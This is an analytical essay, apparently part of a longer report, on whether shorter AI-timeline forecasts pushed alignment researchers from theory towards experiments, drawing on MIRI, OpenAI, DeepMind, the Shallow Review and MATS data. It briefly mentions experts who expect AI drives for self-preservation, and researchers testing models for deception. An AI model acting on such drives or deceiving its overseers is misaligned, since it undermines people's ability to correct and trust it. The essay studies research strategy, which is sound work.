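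MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gave two reasons for the institute's change of direction. MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop AI development for a very long time. Its leaders had been surprised by how seriously the public and politicians took the risk of extinction. An article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* had drawn a large audience, prominent AI scientists had spoken out, and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, had attended a US Senate forum where the host asked everyone for their probability of doomsday.

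The second reason probably explains more of the timing. MIRI said it already had short timelines before ChatGPT appeared, and the new models made only some of its staff more pessimistic. Views on policy changed much more. In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky doubted that stirring up public fear would achieve more than a short delay, and he worried that governments would respond by racing to build AGI first. By 2023 he was publicly calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs.

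Bourgon had just become chief executive, which may also explain the change, although Soares and Yudkowsky had evidently lost hope in the research some time before.

A short timeline wasn't enough by itself to justify giving up theory. With the poll's nine-year median, theory is still worth more than experiments in the worked example, by 1.39 to 0.86. Experiments come out ahead only if theory takes more than about sixteen years or is worth much less than three times as much as experiments. Many of MIRI's leaders would have agreed that theory takes that long. At 25 years, the length of one stage in Soares's toy model, theory is worth only 0.44. But they also thought that most experimental work missed the central problem, so rejecting theory left them with no technical option they liked. They went into policy, which is consistent with the simple model's result for people who believe only in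 theory.

One member of staff, Lisa Thiergart, had seen the same evidence as her colleagues but dissented in a note to the document. She agreed that MIRI could help with communication in the short term, but she thought research was its real advantage in the medium to long term, and she wanted it to hire more empirical researchers. She had in mind work that would help regulators, such as safety standards, and theoretical frameworks that drew on the institute's experience with agent foundations. She also doubted that substantial regulation would come within one to three years.

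The agent foundations team left a few months later. MIRI (2024) announced in June that Garrabrant and the others would continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had originally sponsored the team, but as AI progressed rapidly, they became increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would yield "significant results within the relevant timeframes", and so moved on to other priorities.

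This statement is closer to the common story than any other from an alignment organisation. In it, MIRI links the lower prospects of theoretical research to the pace of AI and gives that as its reason for withdrawing support. The statement also matches what Manheim had reported about Yudkowsky, although MIRI is paraphrasing Yudkowsky's view, not quoting him.

One way to test this reason is to ask what MIRI's leaders would have wanted with more time. The institute was now campaigning for a halt that could give theorists decades to work. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of the announcement (MIRI, 2024), a reader asked why the institute wouldn't at least fund research on problems that somebody would have to solve during the pause. A MIRI employee answered that it still funded some alignment research and was open to funding more, including work that would be valuable only if there were a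 pause. The employee thought it was good that the agent foundations team existed, but said the institute's leaders didn't have enough hope in that research in particular.

This suggests that Soares and Yudkowsky had an objection besides time. They also held that people shouldn't attempt technical alignment at their current level of intelligence. They would prefer that humanity first become smarter, for instance by copying minds into computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. A long pause would make that possible, but they wouldn't necessarily resume funding Garrabrant's team.

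In its defence, MIRI considered a halt very unlikely. Someone who gives a halt a one-in-twenty chance, for example, would see little value in even good research that helps only if a halt happens, so they could consistently drop theory because of short timelines. But MIRI's leaders were staking most of the institute's efforts on a halt, and if one happened, some theory would presumably be useful.

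The researchers reached a different conclusion than their leaders did. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated it as part of its change of strategy. More than a month after losing his job, he hadn't secured funding, but he planned to return to thinking about what he considered most important and asked readers to support the work directly. A new network applied for grants on behalf of several former members and received relatively little. If timelines had been decisive for everyone, we might have expected some of the theorists to switch to experiments at this point, since more money was available for them, though the theorists' expertise and belief in their work were obvious reasons not to.

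In reply to a question on the Effective Altruism Forum about what MIRI was doing, a member of its communications team said that it still did some alignment research, "though much less than before", and had set up a team to study the technical side of AI governance.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a British fund

MIRI's unusual history makes it a poor guide to how AI companies choose their research. In 2023, OpenAI launched a Superalignment team with an explicit deadline of four years to solve alignment. It disbanded the team the following year, after both of the team's leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, said that the team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. The deadline was still three years away, and both Leike and his critics explained what had happened without referring to a new forecast.

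Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published in April 2025, is closer to the common account. The company called its timelines highly uncertain but thought it plausible that very capable AI would arrive by 2030. It therefore preferred safety measures it could adopt quickly, which in practice meant ones that fit its existing training methods. It also expected AI to keep developing along current lines without sudden jumps, so that researchers could learn about future systems by studying current ones.

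DeepMind favours prosaic and mostly empirical work here because 2030 is a possible date, though it didn't claim that the date was likely. But a developer with its own frontier models has other reasons to choose methods that suit them: its staff know those methods well, it needs them for its products, and few outsiders can do experiments on the same scale. The paper sets out an approach and doesn't record a change of direction, so we can't tell what DeepMind would have preferred with a later forecast.

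In late 2025 Neel Nanda and his colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team said they had moved from the ambitious goal of reverse-engineering neural networks to a pragmatic approach, in which they pick problems that matter for the safety of AGI and check their progress on measurable tasks. They said that progress on reverse-engineering had disappointed them, that existing techniques struggled with complex behaviour in large models, and that more capable models had made it possible to study new questions experimentally.

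Leo Gao of OpenAI replied by arguing for ambitious interpretability, which aims to understand fully how networks work. He pointed to progress in finding simpler and more faithful descriptions of the computations inside them. The two sides mostly disagreed about how tractable the ambitious programme was. Short timelines would strengthen the pragmatic case, as they did for Ajeya Cotra when she compared interpretability with testing models' behaviour. But someone who expects AGI in 2060 could still accept all of Nanda's reasons. Both approaches are also empirical, so this is not a dispute between theory and experiment.

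In contrast to DeepMind's paper, the UK AI Security Institute encourages theoretical work even though it presents alignment as urgent. Its Alignment Project, a research fund launched in 2025, invites work in complexity theory, learning theory and game theory as well as experiments on models. The fund is weak evidence about individuals, because a funder can support more methods than one researcher can pursue, but it does count against the idea that urgency leaves no room for theory.

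### How often timelines were the reason

Leaving out the British fund, which had no earlier direction to change, there are seven decisions to compare:

| Decision | What the organisation said about timing | Role of timelines in the stated reasons | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI adds a software-based programme, 2017 | AGI before 2035 moderately more likely | One of several | More money, ideas from 2015, a use for engineers |
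| MIRI gives up on that programme, 2020 | Work too slow for the time available | One of several | Flawed theory, poor execution, new working habits |
| MIRI puts policy first, 2023 | Median of nine years in a staff poll | One of several | A more receptive public, a new chief executive |
| MIRI parts with its theorists, 2024 | No results within the relevant timeframes | Main reason | Doubts about the research itself, a poor fit with campaigning |
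| OpenAI closes its Superalignment team, 2024 | A four-year target, not revised | None | Departures, disputes over computing power |
| Google DeepMind sets out its safety approach, 2025 | Very capable AI plausible by 2030 | One of several | Existing skills, products and models |
| Its interpretability team turns pragmatic, 2025 | No change of forecast among the main reasons | None | Disappointing results, better models to study |

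Organisations gave AI timelines as the main reason for one of the seven decisions to change direction, as one of several reasons for four, and not as a reason for the other two. These proportions mean little, because a single institute made four of the seven decisions. Its leaders think about timelines more than most, and the same two men influenced all four of its decisions.

In the five cases where timelines played some part in the change, only DeepMind ended up doing experiments on today's kind of AI. MIRI moved first to software of its own design, then to a search for new ideas, and finally out of most technical research. Its leaders thought that time was short and lost faith in theory, but they never came to favour experiments on today's kind of AI, contrary to the common view of how short timelines affect research preferences.

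## How the field's mix of research moved as forecasts moved

If short timelines turn people away from theory, theory's share of the field's research should have fallen as forecasts got shorter. To test this, we need a count of research by type and a record of forecasts over the same years, and both have gaps.

### Counting research by type

The most detailed count comes from *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a catalogue that sorts a year of public work into about 70 research agendas. It covers the twelve months to the end of November 2025. Adding up the papers and posts under each agenda gives these totals:

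| Branch | Agendas | Papers and posts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box safety (training, filtering and monitoring models from outside) | 25 | 222 | 27% |
| White-box safety (mostly interpretability) | 14 | 202 | 24% |
| Evaluations | 12 | 183 | 22% |
| Theory | 9 | 65 | 8% |
| Systems of many AIs and people | 6 | 62 | 8% |
| AI companies' own entries | – | 53 | 6% |
| Getting AI to solve alignment | 5 | 25 | 3% |
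| Safety by construction | 3 | 13 | 2% |

The compilers also guessed how many people work full-time on most of the agendas. They guessed 14 to 73 people in total for eight of the nine theoretical agendas, and 100 to 200 for reverse-engineering neural networks. The total for the theoretical agendas counts some people twice, because a researcher can appear under several agendas.

Eight percent is probably too low for theory as a whole. The compilers group work by shared methods, aims or collaborators, so some theory ends up in other branches. Examples include game theory for groups of AI systems (12 papers and posts), designs with mathematical safety guarantees (5), models of how an assistant learns what a person wants (5), research on the brain's social instincts (6) and work on how structure develops inside a network during training (14). Adding these brings the total to 107, or 13%, though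 some of that work is experimental. The Theory branch also combines agent foundations with the Alignment Research Center's work on neural networks, so its size doesn't show how many theorists assume prosaic AI.

Counting papers also underrepresents researchers who publish slowly. If theorists publish half as often as everyone else, 8% of the papers would come from about 15% of the people. In *Methodology*, the compilers concede that they "mostly capture legible work on legible problems". They searched preprints for phrases such as "AI safety" and went through forum posts, so a theorist who spends three years on a definition and shows it only to colleagues is not counted.

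Comparing editions doesn't show whether theory's share has fallen, because both the search and the categories changed. The 2025 edition has about 800 links, up from about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. The compilers estimate that the field is growing by around 20% a year, which would account for only about 60 of the 500 links added since 2024. Most of the rest presumably come from a more thorough search, since the compilers say they looked harder. Theory was one of four main branches in the 2023 edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*. The 2025 edition has eight branches and divides much of the empirical work by whether researchers look inside the model.

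Evaluations are the only area with something like a trend. The 2023 edition estimated that 13 people worked on them at the Alignment Research Center and about 50 elsewhere. A year later, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* estimated more than 100. The 2025 edition split evaluations into twelve agendas and estimated that two of those had over 100 people each. Work on evaluations has almost certainly grown, even though these estimates are rough. In 2024 the compilers spent only about an hour on each entry, and one agent foundations group that they put at one to ten people turned out to have about two.

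That growth doesn't mean that theorists have been leaving, since new experimenters are enough to shrink theory's share.

### Applicants and mentors at MATS

MATS, a training programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, divided its 86 prospective mentors for winter 2024–25 into five tracks. Interpretability had 28% of the mentors, oversight and control 21%, governance 17%, "agency" 17% and evaluations 16%. The agency track is the closest to theory. It covers agent foundations, but also value learning, cooperative AI and shard theory, an account of how training shapes what a system values.

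Selection changed the mix of research. MATS accepted 11 of the 18 applicants in oversight and control, 6 of the 15 in agency, and 7 of the 24 in interpretability. Twelve advisers had rated the applicants, mostly in their own fields, and one adviser worked on agent foundations. MATS took some applicants with middling ratings to keep the research diverse. Of the trainees, 13% had a mentor in agency. That share depended at least as much on the judgement of advisers and staff as on what newcomers wanted to do.

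MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of an unsigned analysis of the selection process, gives summer 2026 figures for a track called Theory. Applicants could choose as many tracks as they liked. Of 2,203 applicants, 76% chose the Empirical track and 31% chose Theory, including at least 167 who chose both. Among the 126 who received offers, 85% had chosen Empirical and 29% had chosen Theory.

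The 13% and 29% figures measure different things, so they don't show that theory's share more than doubled in eighteen months. The 13% counts trainees by their mentor's single track, while the 29% counts everyone who ticked a box for theory, including people who then received places on empirical projects. Newcomers could still train in theory, since MATS's *Summer 2026* advertised places both at the Alignment Research Center and in agent foundations with Abram Demski.

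MATS's older figures vary a good deal, mostly within empirical work. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* reports that a fifth of final projects involved mechanistic interpretability and a third involved evaluations or demonstrations. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 52% of presentations featured interpretability. MATS then planned to reduce interpretability from 44% of trainees' research to 35% and raise oversight and control from 17% to 27%, citing its research priorities and the mentors available. By winter 2024–25, 23% of trainees worked on interpretability.

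These figures use different units, but forecasts are unlikely to explain such a large rise and fall within eighteen months. MATS wrote in *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* that its management hadn't changed its timelines much, because they were already fairly short. One reader of the 2023 figures suspected instead that projects with clear feedback were crowding out speculative ones. MATS staff, who are well placed to know, have also described a growing shift from theoretical to empirical mentors and agendas, though they didn't give yearly figures.

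Nobody seems to have a comparable count of funding. The 2025 review lists funders for many agendas but no longer collates the amounts.

### Which forecasts got shorter, and when

The longest-running series of forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and separately when machines will be able to fully take over every occupation. Metaculus has a running question about the first general AI system. The first two Metaculus dates below come from an account by 80,000 Hours, and the last comes from the site's own question list.

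| Event | Year of forecast | Median date | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines better at every task (AI Impacts) | 2016 | 2061 | 45 years |
| | 2022 | 2060 | 38 years |
| | 2023 | 2047 | 24 years |
| Every occupation automatable (AI Impacts) | 2016 | about 2136 | 120 years |
| | 2022 | 2164 | 142 years |
| | 2023 | 2116 | 93 years |
| First general AI system (Metaculus) | 2020 | about 2070 | 50 years |
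| | Early 2025 | 2031 | 6 years |
| | July 2026 | October 2032 | 6 years |

Between AI Impacts' 2016 and 2022 surveys, the date forecast for the first event hardly changed, while the date for the second was pushed back by almost three decades, even though the two events sound nearly the same. In 2023, both dates were much earlier. Metaculus forecasters brought their date forward by about four decades between 2020 and early 2025, then pushed it back slightly.

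In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecast that coding would be fully automated several years later than it had predicted that April. In April 2026, it moved its forecast earlier again.

The argument from completion times depends on how many years are left rather than on the forecast date itself. If the date stays fixed, the wait gets a year shorter each year. On Metaculus, the date moved later by over a year between early 2025 and July 2026, so the wait stayed at about six years. In the simple model, a person who followed Metaculus would have had no reason to change methods over that period.

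These forecasters mostly aren't alignment researchers, and nobody has asked the same alignment researchers for their dates every year. The closest evidence comes from two polls described earlier. MIRI's staff gave a median of nine years in autumn 2023, which points to 2032, and the AI safety leaders gave 2033 in February 2026. The polls covered different groups and used different definitions, so they don't establish a trend, but they hardly suggest that insiders' dates were getting much earlier.

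Counts of research by type begin in 2023, after much of the fall in timeline forecasts, including the fastest part. The field has probably become more empirical since then, judging by the growth of evaluations and what MATS staff say, but forecasts moved in both directions over those years.

### Why a matching trend would prove little

If someone filled the gap and found that theory's share had fallen every year since 2020 while forecasts got shorter, the two would be strongly correlated, but that wouldn't show they were connected. Any two series that each move steadily in one direction are strongly correlated, so theory's share would correlate about as strongly with the number of people using chatbots.

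Capable language models are the obvious common cause, because they shortened many people's timelines and made experiments much easier. Evan Hubinger preferred empirical work because of how much easier experiments had become. A graduate student can now test a model for deception over a weekend without training anything. If easier experiments explain most of the change, the field would have become more empirical even if nobody had revised a forecast.

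To separate the effect of timelines from that of better models, we would need a period when the two pushed the mix of research in opposite directions. Late 2025 might be one, since the AI Futures Project lengthened its forecasts while models kept becoming more useful for experiments. If timelines determine the mix, theory's share should have recovered a little among people who followed that revision, but if better models determine it, the share of experiments should have kept growing. The revision was short-lived, though, and changing projects takes months, so only a large count of research, repeated often, could detect the difference.

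A trend across the field can also have the opposite sign to the relationship between individuals. The following numbers are invented:

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Theorists | 40, who expect AGI in 15 years | 40, who expect AGI in 5 years |
| Experimenters | 60, who expect AGI in 20 years | 360, who expect AGI in 8 years |
| Average wait across the field | 18 years | 7.7 years |
| Theory's share | 40% | 10% |

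Over these five years, the average expected wait for AGI falls by more than half and theory's share of research falls by three quarters, as the common story predicts. Yet in both years theorists expect AGI sooner than experimenters do, so a survey in either year would find that shorter timelines go with theory. Social scientists use the term "ecological fallacy" for the mistake of inferring differences between individuals from changes in group averages.

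MATS is well placed to follow the same people over time instead, because it has analysed applications from five cohorts and can identify people who applied more than once (MATS, 2026). If the application form included a question about timelines, MATS could check whether applicants whose forecasts had shortened were more likely to drop the Theory track than those whose forecasts hadn't changed. This would cover only people trying to enter the field, but they are the ones still choosing a method.

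### What AI research tools change

In the worked example so far, experiments take two years and theory takes ten. Those assumed times are based on work done by people, and AI is starting to do some of that work.

For experiments, the closest evidence is Anthropic's test of AI agents on training methods, mentioned earlier and published in August 2026 as a study of automated alignment researchers. Such work suits automation because an agent can train a model, score it and try again without waiting for anyone. But a score covers only failures somebody thought to test for, and a method that works on today's models may not work on more capable ones.

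For theory, the nearest evidence comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

A release like this is relevant to only part of alignment theory. Lean can check that a theorem follows from a definition, but it can't check whether a definition of, say, a trustworthy agent captures what people mean by trust. Researchers in agent foundations spend much of their time on whether definitions capture the intended concepts. The Alignment Research Center's estimates for neural networks are probably easier to automate, since researchers can compare them with what a network does.

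We can put faster research into the formula for the flip point:

| Effect of AI tools | Experiments take | Theory takes | Flip point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 years | 10 years | 5.0 years |
| Experiments four times as fast | 0.5 years | 10 years | 6.0 years |
| Experiments four times as fast and worth twice as much | 0.5 years | 10 years | 16.2 years |
| Both four times as fast | 0.5 years | 2.5 years | 1.3 years |
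| Theory's proofs become instant, but its concepts still take 6 years | 2 years | 6 years | 2.5 years |

Speeding up experiments alone has a limited effect, because they already take only two years. Even instant experiments would raise the flip point only to 6.3 years. Automation would help experiments much more if it let people run enough of them to make the results more valuable. If AI speeds up both methods equally, the balance moves towards theory, because the gap between their completion times shrinks. A person with a four-year median should then switch from experiments to theory, even if their forecast hasn't changed.

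The last row of the table is arguably the most realistic for agent foundations, although its split of four years for proofs and six for concepts is a guess. If the concepts take nine of the ten years, making the proofs instant would lower the flip point only to about 4.4 years.

The table also assumes the tools are available from the start. Someone choosing a project today has to guess when the tools will arrive, and those that can do most of the conceptual work may come only shortly before AGI. In that case, theorists must again rely on the argument that AI could finish their unfinished work.

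MATS suggests that demand for skilled experimenters may ease as AI takes over more of their work, while people with theoretical ideas may become more useful because AI agents can test those ideas for them. This is speculation about the labour market, but consistent with the table. If it's right, the field could become more theoretical even as timelines shorten.

Automation will also make the counts harder to interpret. OpenAI's single release contains nearly as many manuscripts as the 2025 review has links. If one in twenty manuscripts in a release of that size dealt with alignment theory, the Theory branch's output for the year would rise by more than half, even if no researcher had changed their mind about which work is worth doing.

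## Other beliefs and circumstances that could explain the link

In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant thought that if many developers build AGI gradually, the best technical research will have less to do with agent foundations and more to do with neural networks. Another suspected the first of conflating three expectations, as people often do: that AGI will be prosaic, that it will arrive soon, and that it will arrive through a slow takeoff with several competing developers. The second participant thought the first two would make agent foundations less promising relative to work on neural networks, but the third might not.

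If people hold these beliefs as a bundle, timelines could predict method preferences in a survey even if another belief in the bundle causes those preferences. Experts seem to hold some beliefs about AI in bundles, as Field found two clusters in their answers. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that we can always switch off an AI that misbehaves, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected drives for self-preservation to emerge and wanted technical researchers to worry about catastrophe.

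Field's map of the strongest correlations includes neither a forecast of when AGI will arrive nor the statement that existing paradigms can produce it. The map is therefore evidence that views tend to cluster, but not that beliefs about timelines cluster with preferences for particular alignment research.

### Whether current techniques will lead to AGI

People who think today's techniques are enough to reach AGI have reason to expect it sooner, because no new techniques would have to be discovered first. They also have more reason to run experiments on today's models, because the results are more likely to apply to AGI. This belief alone could explain the whole link between timelines and methods.

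In a hypothetical group of 200 researchers, half expect current techniques to lead to AGI. In that half, 80% have short timelines and 80% favour empirical work. In the other half, both figures are 20%. Within each half, timelines and research preference are independent.

| | Favour empirical work | Favour theory |
|---|---|---|
| Expect current techniques, short timeline | 64 | 16 |
| Expect current techniques, long timeline | 16 | 4 |
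| Expect other techniques, short timeline | 4 | 16 |
| Expect other techniques, long timeline | 16 | 64 |

In a survey without a question about techniques, 68% of people with short timelines would favour empirical work, compared with 32% of people with long ones, a correlation of 0.36. But timelines don't predict this preference within the half who expect current techniques or the half who don't. In the first half, 80% favour empirical work whether their timelines are short or long.

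If a single factor explains the entire link between two measures, their correlation is the product of each measure's correlation with that factor. Here both measures have a correlation of 0.6 with the factor, so their correlation with each other is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A single weak influence can therefore explain only a small correlation. To produce a correlation of 0.2 between timelines and methods, a single confounder would need a correlation of about 0.45 with each, though several weaker confounders could together have the same effect.

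The same table could also arise if the common story is true. People who come to expect AGI soon may conclude that nobody has time to replace current techniques, and so take up experiments. The belief about techniques would then be part of how timelines affect methods, not a rival explanation. If everyone in the example reasoned this way, a researcher whose timeline went from long to short would go from 32% to 68% likely to favour empirical work. If the belief about techniques came first, changing only the forecast would not change which work the researcher favoured. An analyst can't tell these cases apart from a survey taken only once. In the first case, an analyst who compared only people with the same view of techniques would wrongly conclude that timelines had no effect.

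Imprecise answers cause the opposite mistake, making timelines seem to matter in their own right when they don't. Suppose the belief about techniques fully explains the link between timelines and methods, but one in ten researchers gives the wrong answer about it, perhaps because "current techniques" is vague. Timelines and methods would still have a correlation of about 0.17 among people who gave the same answer.

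Experts differ on whether existing paradigms can produce AGI, and only 27% of Field's respondents agreed that they can. There is less evidence that this belief determines which methods researchers favour. Two of McLean's interviewees doubted that today's designs were enough but still favoured empirical work, which suggests that the link may be weaker than in the example.

### How hard alignment is and how fast AI will take off

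Someone who thinks alignment is very hard may doubt that experiments on today's models will reveal the problems that matter, and so prefer theory. Pessimists about AI risk also tend to expect AGI sooner; the correlation was about 0.25 in the 2026 survey of AI safety leaders.

This confounder would partly hide the link that the common story predicts. If pessimism pushes people towards theory with a strength of 0.4, and its correlation with short timelines is 0.25, this alone would produce a correlation of about 0.1 between short timelines and theory. If short timelines also pushed people away from theory with a strength of 0.2, a survey would show a link of only about 0.1. The 0.4 is invented, but MIRI's leaders did combine short timelines with great pessimism and little interest in experiments on current models. A risk estimate is also only a rough measure of how hard someone thinks alignment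 is, since it includes the chance that developers will ignore a solution.

The forum participants argued mainly about takeoff. The second participant explained the issue using the "alignment tax", the extra time, money and computing power needed to build a safe AI that can do the same things as an unsafe one. If many developers were competing, all of them might accept a tax of 1%, but far fewer would use a hundred times as much computing power and spend three more years on testing. If one developer were clearly ahead after a fast takeoff, it might have enough of a head start to accept even a high tax.

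So if agent foundations could only produce safe AI at a high alignment tax, it would be almost useless in a slow takeoff with many developers and slightly more useful in a fast one. The second participant doubted the premise, and thought that people who work on agent foundations would reject it too. A slow takeoff gives a more direct reason to prefer experiments, because people get more chances to learn from failures. Google DeepMind gave a similar reason in 2025 for studying current systems.

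Views about takeoff can also change the dates people give in surveys. For example, two people might both expect AI to match human researchers in 2032, but one expects it to transform the economy by 2033 and the other by 2045. Their timelines for transformative AI would differ by twelve years, even though they agree about when AI will match human researchers. If people who expect a slower transition also tend to prefer experiments, long timelines would go with empirical work, contrary to the usual assumption. So far, this explanation rests more on argument than on data about individuals.

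### Whether there is a precise theory of rational agency

In 2018 Richard Ngo used the term "realism about rationality" for the mindset that intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Momentum has a simple equation, but biologists can't write one for an organism's fitness. Ngo doubted that intelligence was like momentum, and said his scepticism about agent foundations was closely tied to this doubt.

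The worked example's payoff of 3 for theory assumes that a useful theory exists. If one might not exist, a person with a median timeline of fifteen years should prefer theory only if they think the chance that it does is above 48%. With a median of eight years, the threshold is 67%, and with a median below about five years, no probability is high enough. Two people with the same fifteen-year median could therefore favour different methods because one puts the chance at 30% and the other at 70%.

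*Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki summary of the debate that followed, separates the question of whether a precise theory exists from the question of whether it would help anyone align a real system. Rohin Shah's argument, as the summary reconstructs it, is mostly about the second. It holds that engineers can build many layers on a precise theory, each resting on the one below, but only a layer or so on an imprecise one. It also holds that mathematical theories of rationality will always be imprecise, and that real AGI systems will be at least two layers above them.

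According to the summary, Abram Demski would probably reject the last step. He thought that learning to build agents from the ground up would help people predict, at least roughly, what an AI made by machine learning will do. Another critic of Ngo's framing said that even giving up realism about rationality would hardly change their view of MIRI's research. Asking researchers only whether a precise theory exists would therefore miss some of the disagreement about whether to look for one.

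It is less clear how realism about rationality would affect timelines. If intelligence has a simple core, someone might discover it suddenly, which is a reason to expect AGI earlier. But if developers need that discovery and haven't made it yet, AGI could be a long way off. These effects may cancel out, in which case the belief would strongly predict which research methods people favour without linking those methods to timelines.

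Ngo has since said that his position changed dramatically over several years and that he now holds something very close to the view he had criticised. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he says that the principles of agency are scale-free, meaning that the same ones apply to individual minds and to whole societies, so evidence from economics and politics can improve technical alignment research. This is a documented case of someone becoming more sympathetic to theory because of what he thinks intelligence is like. AI timeline forecasts generally got shorter over those years, so if his did too, his views moved in the opposite direction from what the common story predicts.

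### Training, employers and funding

Training in mathematics or engineering affects which methods people choose, and it could also affect their timelines. People who build models see them improve from month to month, so they might expect advanced AI sooner than mathematicians, who may notice how many basic concepts still lack a definition.

Field's results fit only part of this. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent were less likely to have engineering jobs, and the safety researchers knew slightly less about empirical machine learning than the other experts did. But the safety researchers were the group least inclined to think AGI was too far away to worry about. In this sample, then, less knowledge of machine learning went with taking AGI more seriously, not with expecting it later. The sample included very few safety researchers, and many of them had taken part in the same fellowship,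 so these results are weak evidence about theorists and experimenters within alignment research.

In a comment on AE Studio's survey results, MATS reported that interpretability was the research interest that skewed most towards men among 719 applicants. MATS thought this might reflect the number of men in software engineering, physics and mathematics. Interest in cooperative AI skewed towards women. If MATS is right, people's fields partly explain what they want to work on, although the comparison doesn't separate training from other differences between men and women.

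Employers can influence both beliefs by choosing whom to hire and through the views that staff pick up from each other. The clearest data on differences between employers come from a 2021 survey by Rob Bensinger of MIRI, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*. He contacted about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. One question was how likely it is that the future will be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. Here are the answers from the 27 people who named an employer:

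| Employer | People | Median answer | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 66–98% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 43% | 6–50% |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39% | 15–63% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 26% | 2–30% |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 10 | 15% | 10–56% |

Every respondent from MIRI gave a higher number than every respondent who named another employer. Whether a person worked at MIRI accounts for about 57% of the variation in these 27 answers, far more than any factor in AE Studio's survey explains of the variation in support for theory. If timelines and method preferences differed this much between employers, a researcher's employer might predict their method preferences better than their timeline forecast would.

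But Bensinger didn't ask about timelines or methods, and he warned that people's views might have affected whether they replied. His results also don't show why pessimism varied by employer. Pessimists may have applied to MIRI, or people may have become pessimistic after they joined.

Money can influence a researcher's choice of method without changing what they believe. In 2024 MATS said that funders seemed to set a high bar for speculative research into new paradigms. A theorist who can't get a grant may take a job running experiments, and a survey that classified people by their jobs would count this as a preference for experimental work. Researchers with savings can go longer without a grant. Relatedly, Ngo said that pursuing the truth wherever it leads is more fraught for younger and less wealthy researchers.

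A funder's timelines could also matter more than a researcher's. Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) that Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism movement had reached their timelines by bad reasoning, and that these beliefs controlled funding. He asked readers to refute this before he repeated it elsewhere, so it is an unproven accusation. If he is right, funders' forecasts could have influenced which research people did even if no researcher acted on their own forecasts.

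Funders' past beliefs may be hard to establish. In a reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, one reader recalled a private talk that about two people gave in 2018. The speakers either worked closely with Open Philanthropy or were people it treated as senior advisers. They wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on keeping this confidential, because they feared that others would hear that AI was important without hearing that it was dangerous. This is one person's memory of an unnamed event, but it is a reason to be careful with any study that relies on publicly stated timelines.

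### Temperament

AE Studio tested whether personality and values predict what alignment researchers think. It gave respondents' trait scores to a random forest, a program that builds many decision trees from random parts of the data and combines their predictions. The program predicted answers to various alignment questions significantly better than chance.

One of the questions was about method and asked how promising people found work on controlling AI, such as removing deception or editing models. The program relied most on people's self-control to predict their answers. It relied most on how much they valued liberty to predict their support for a pause in AI development.

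AE Studio weighted the answers so that the program couldn't do well by always guessing the most common one. But its write-up doesn't report how accurate the predictions were, and "better than chance" could mean only slightly better. If a question has five possible answers, a program that is right 30% of the time beats random guessing, which is right 20% of the time. The program's reliance on self-control also doesn't show whether people with more of it liked this kind of research more or less.

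Temperament can explain the link between timelines and methods only if the same traits predict both. Anxious people, for example, might expect AGI sooner and also prefer work with quick results. AE Studio doesn't report which traits were associated with expecting AGI within five years. Even a trait that had a correlation of 0.3 with both timelines and support for experiments would produce a correlation of only 0.09 between the two, so temperament is unlikely to explain a strong link by itself.

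### Timelines that come from work or colleagues

Causation may also run the other way, with people adopting timelines that suit the work they already do. One commenter on Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gave about a 50% chance that AI research and development will be fully automated within five years, but aimed their own work at short timelines partly because extra effort makes more difference there. They also thought it was psychologically easier to plan for the near future. Someone who spends every day planning for AGI in two years could easily start to forecast it, although the commenter didn't report this happening to them.

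People have accused both sides of the timelines debate of bias. In a 2019 forum debate, one side argued that technology companies, and the researchers who depend on them, benefit from saying that AGI is near. Others replied that many established researchers had the opposite incentive, since they feared losing credibility and funding if the hype collapsed. Six years later, one participant who had worried about hype wrote that they had greatly underestimated AI's practical impact. Having a motive to make a forecast doesn't prove that the motive produced it or that the forecast is wrong.

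In Field's survey, people in industry were slightly less confident in current techniques than academics, scoring 2.29 out of 5 compared with 2.40. We might expect them to be especially confident if daily work with AI systems makes people expect AGI sooner. But only about fourteen people from industry answered, and they may not have worked on the most advanced models.

There is better evidence that people get their timelines from each other. *Deference on AI timelines* (2023) reports a survey in which 91 forum users named up to three people whose views on timelines they relied on most. The two most common answers were Ajeya Cotra and the respondents' own independent judgement, each at least twice as common as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. The survey was open to anyone, and respondents may have exaggerated how independently they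 think. One reader of the results admitted that their own view owed a great deal to the dates Cotra and Kokotajlo had given. Demski also reported that his forecast changed depending on whom he had last talked to.

Newcomers who take their timeline from Christiano or Yudkowsky may well adopt that person's view of research too, though this is conjecture because the survey covered only timelines. In that case, the two beliefs would be correlated even if neither had caused the other.

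*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022) warns that people may be treating each other's forecasts as independent evidence when all of them come from the same ten or so people. Groups who talk mostly to each other could also converge on similar timelines for no good reason. A commenter added that people may become more confident that deep learning will lead to AGI when an outside critic they distrust says it can't.

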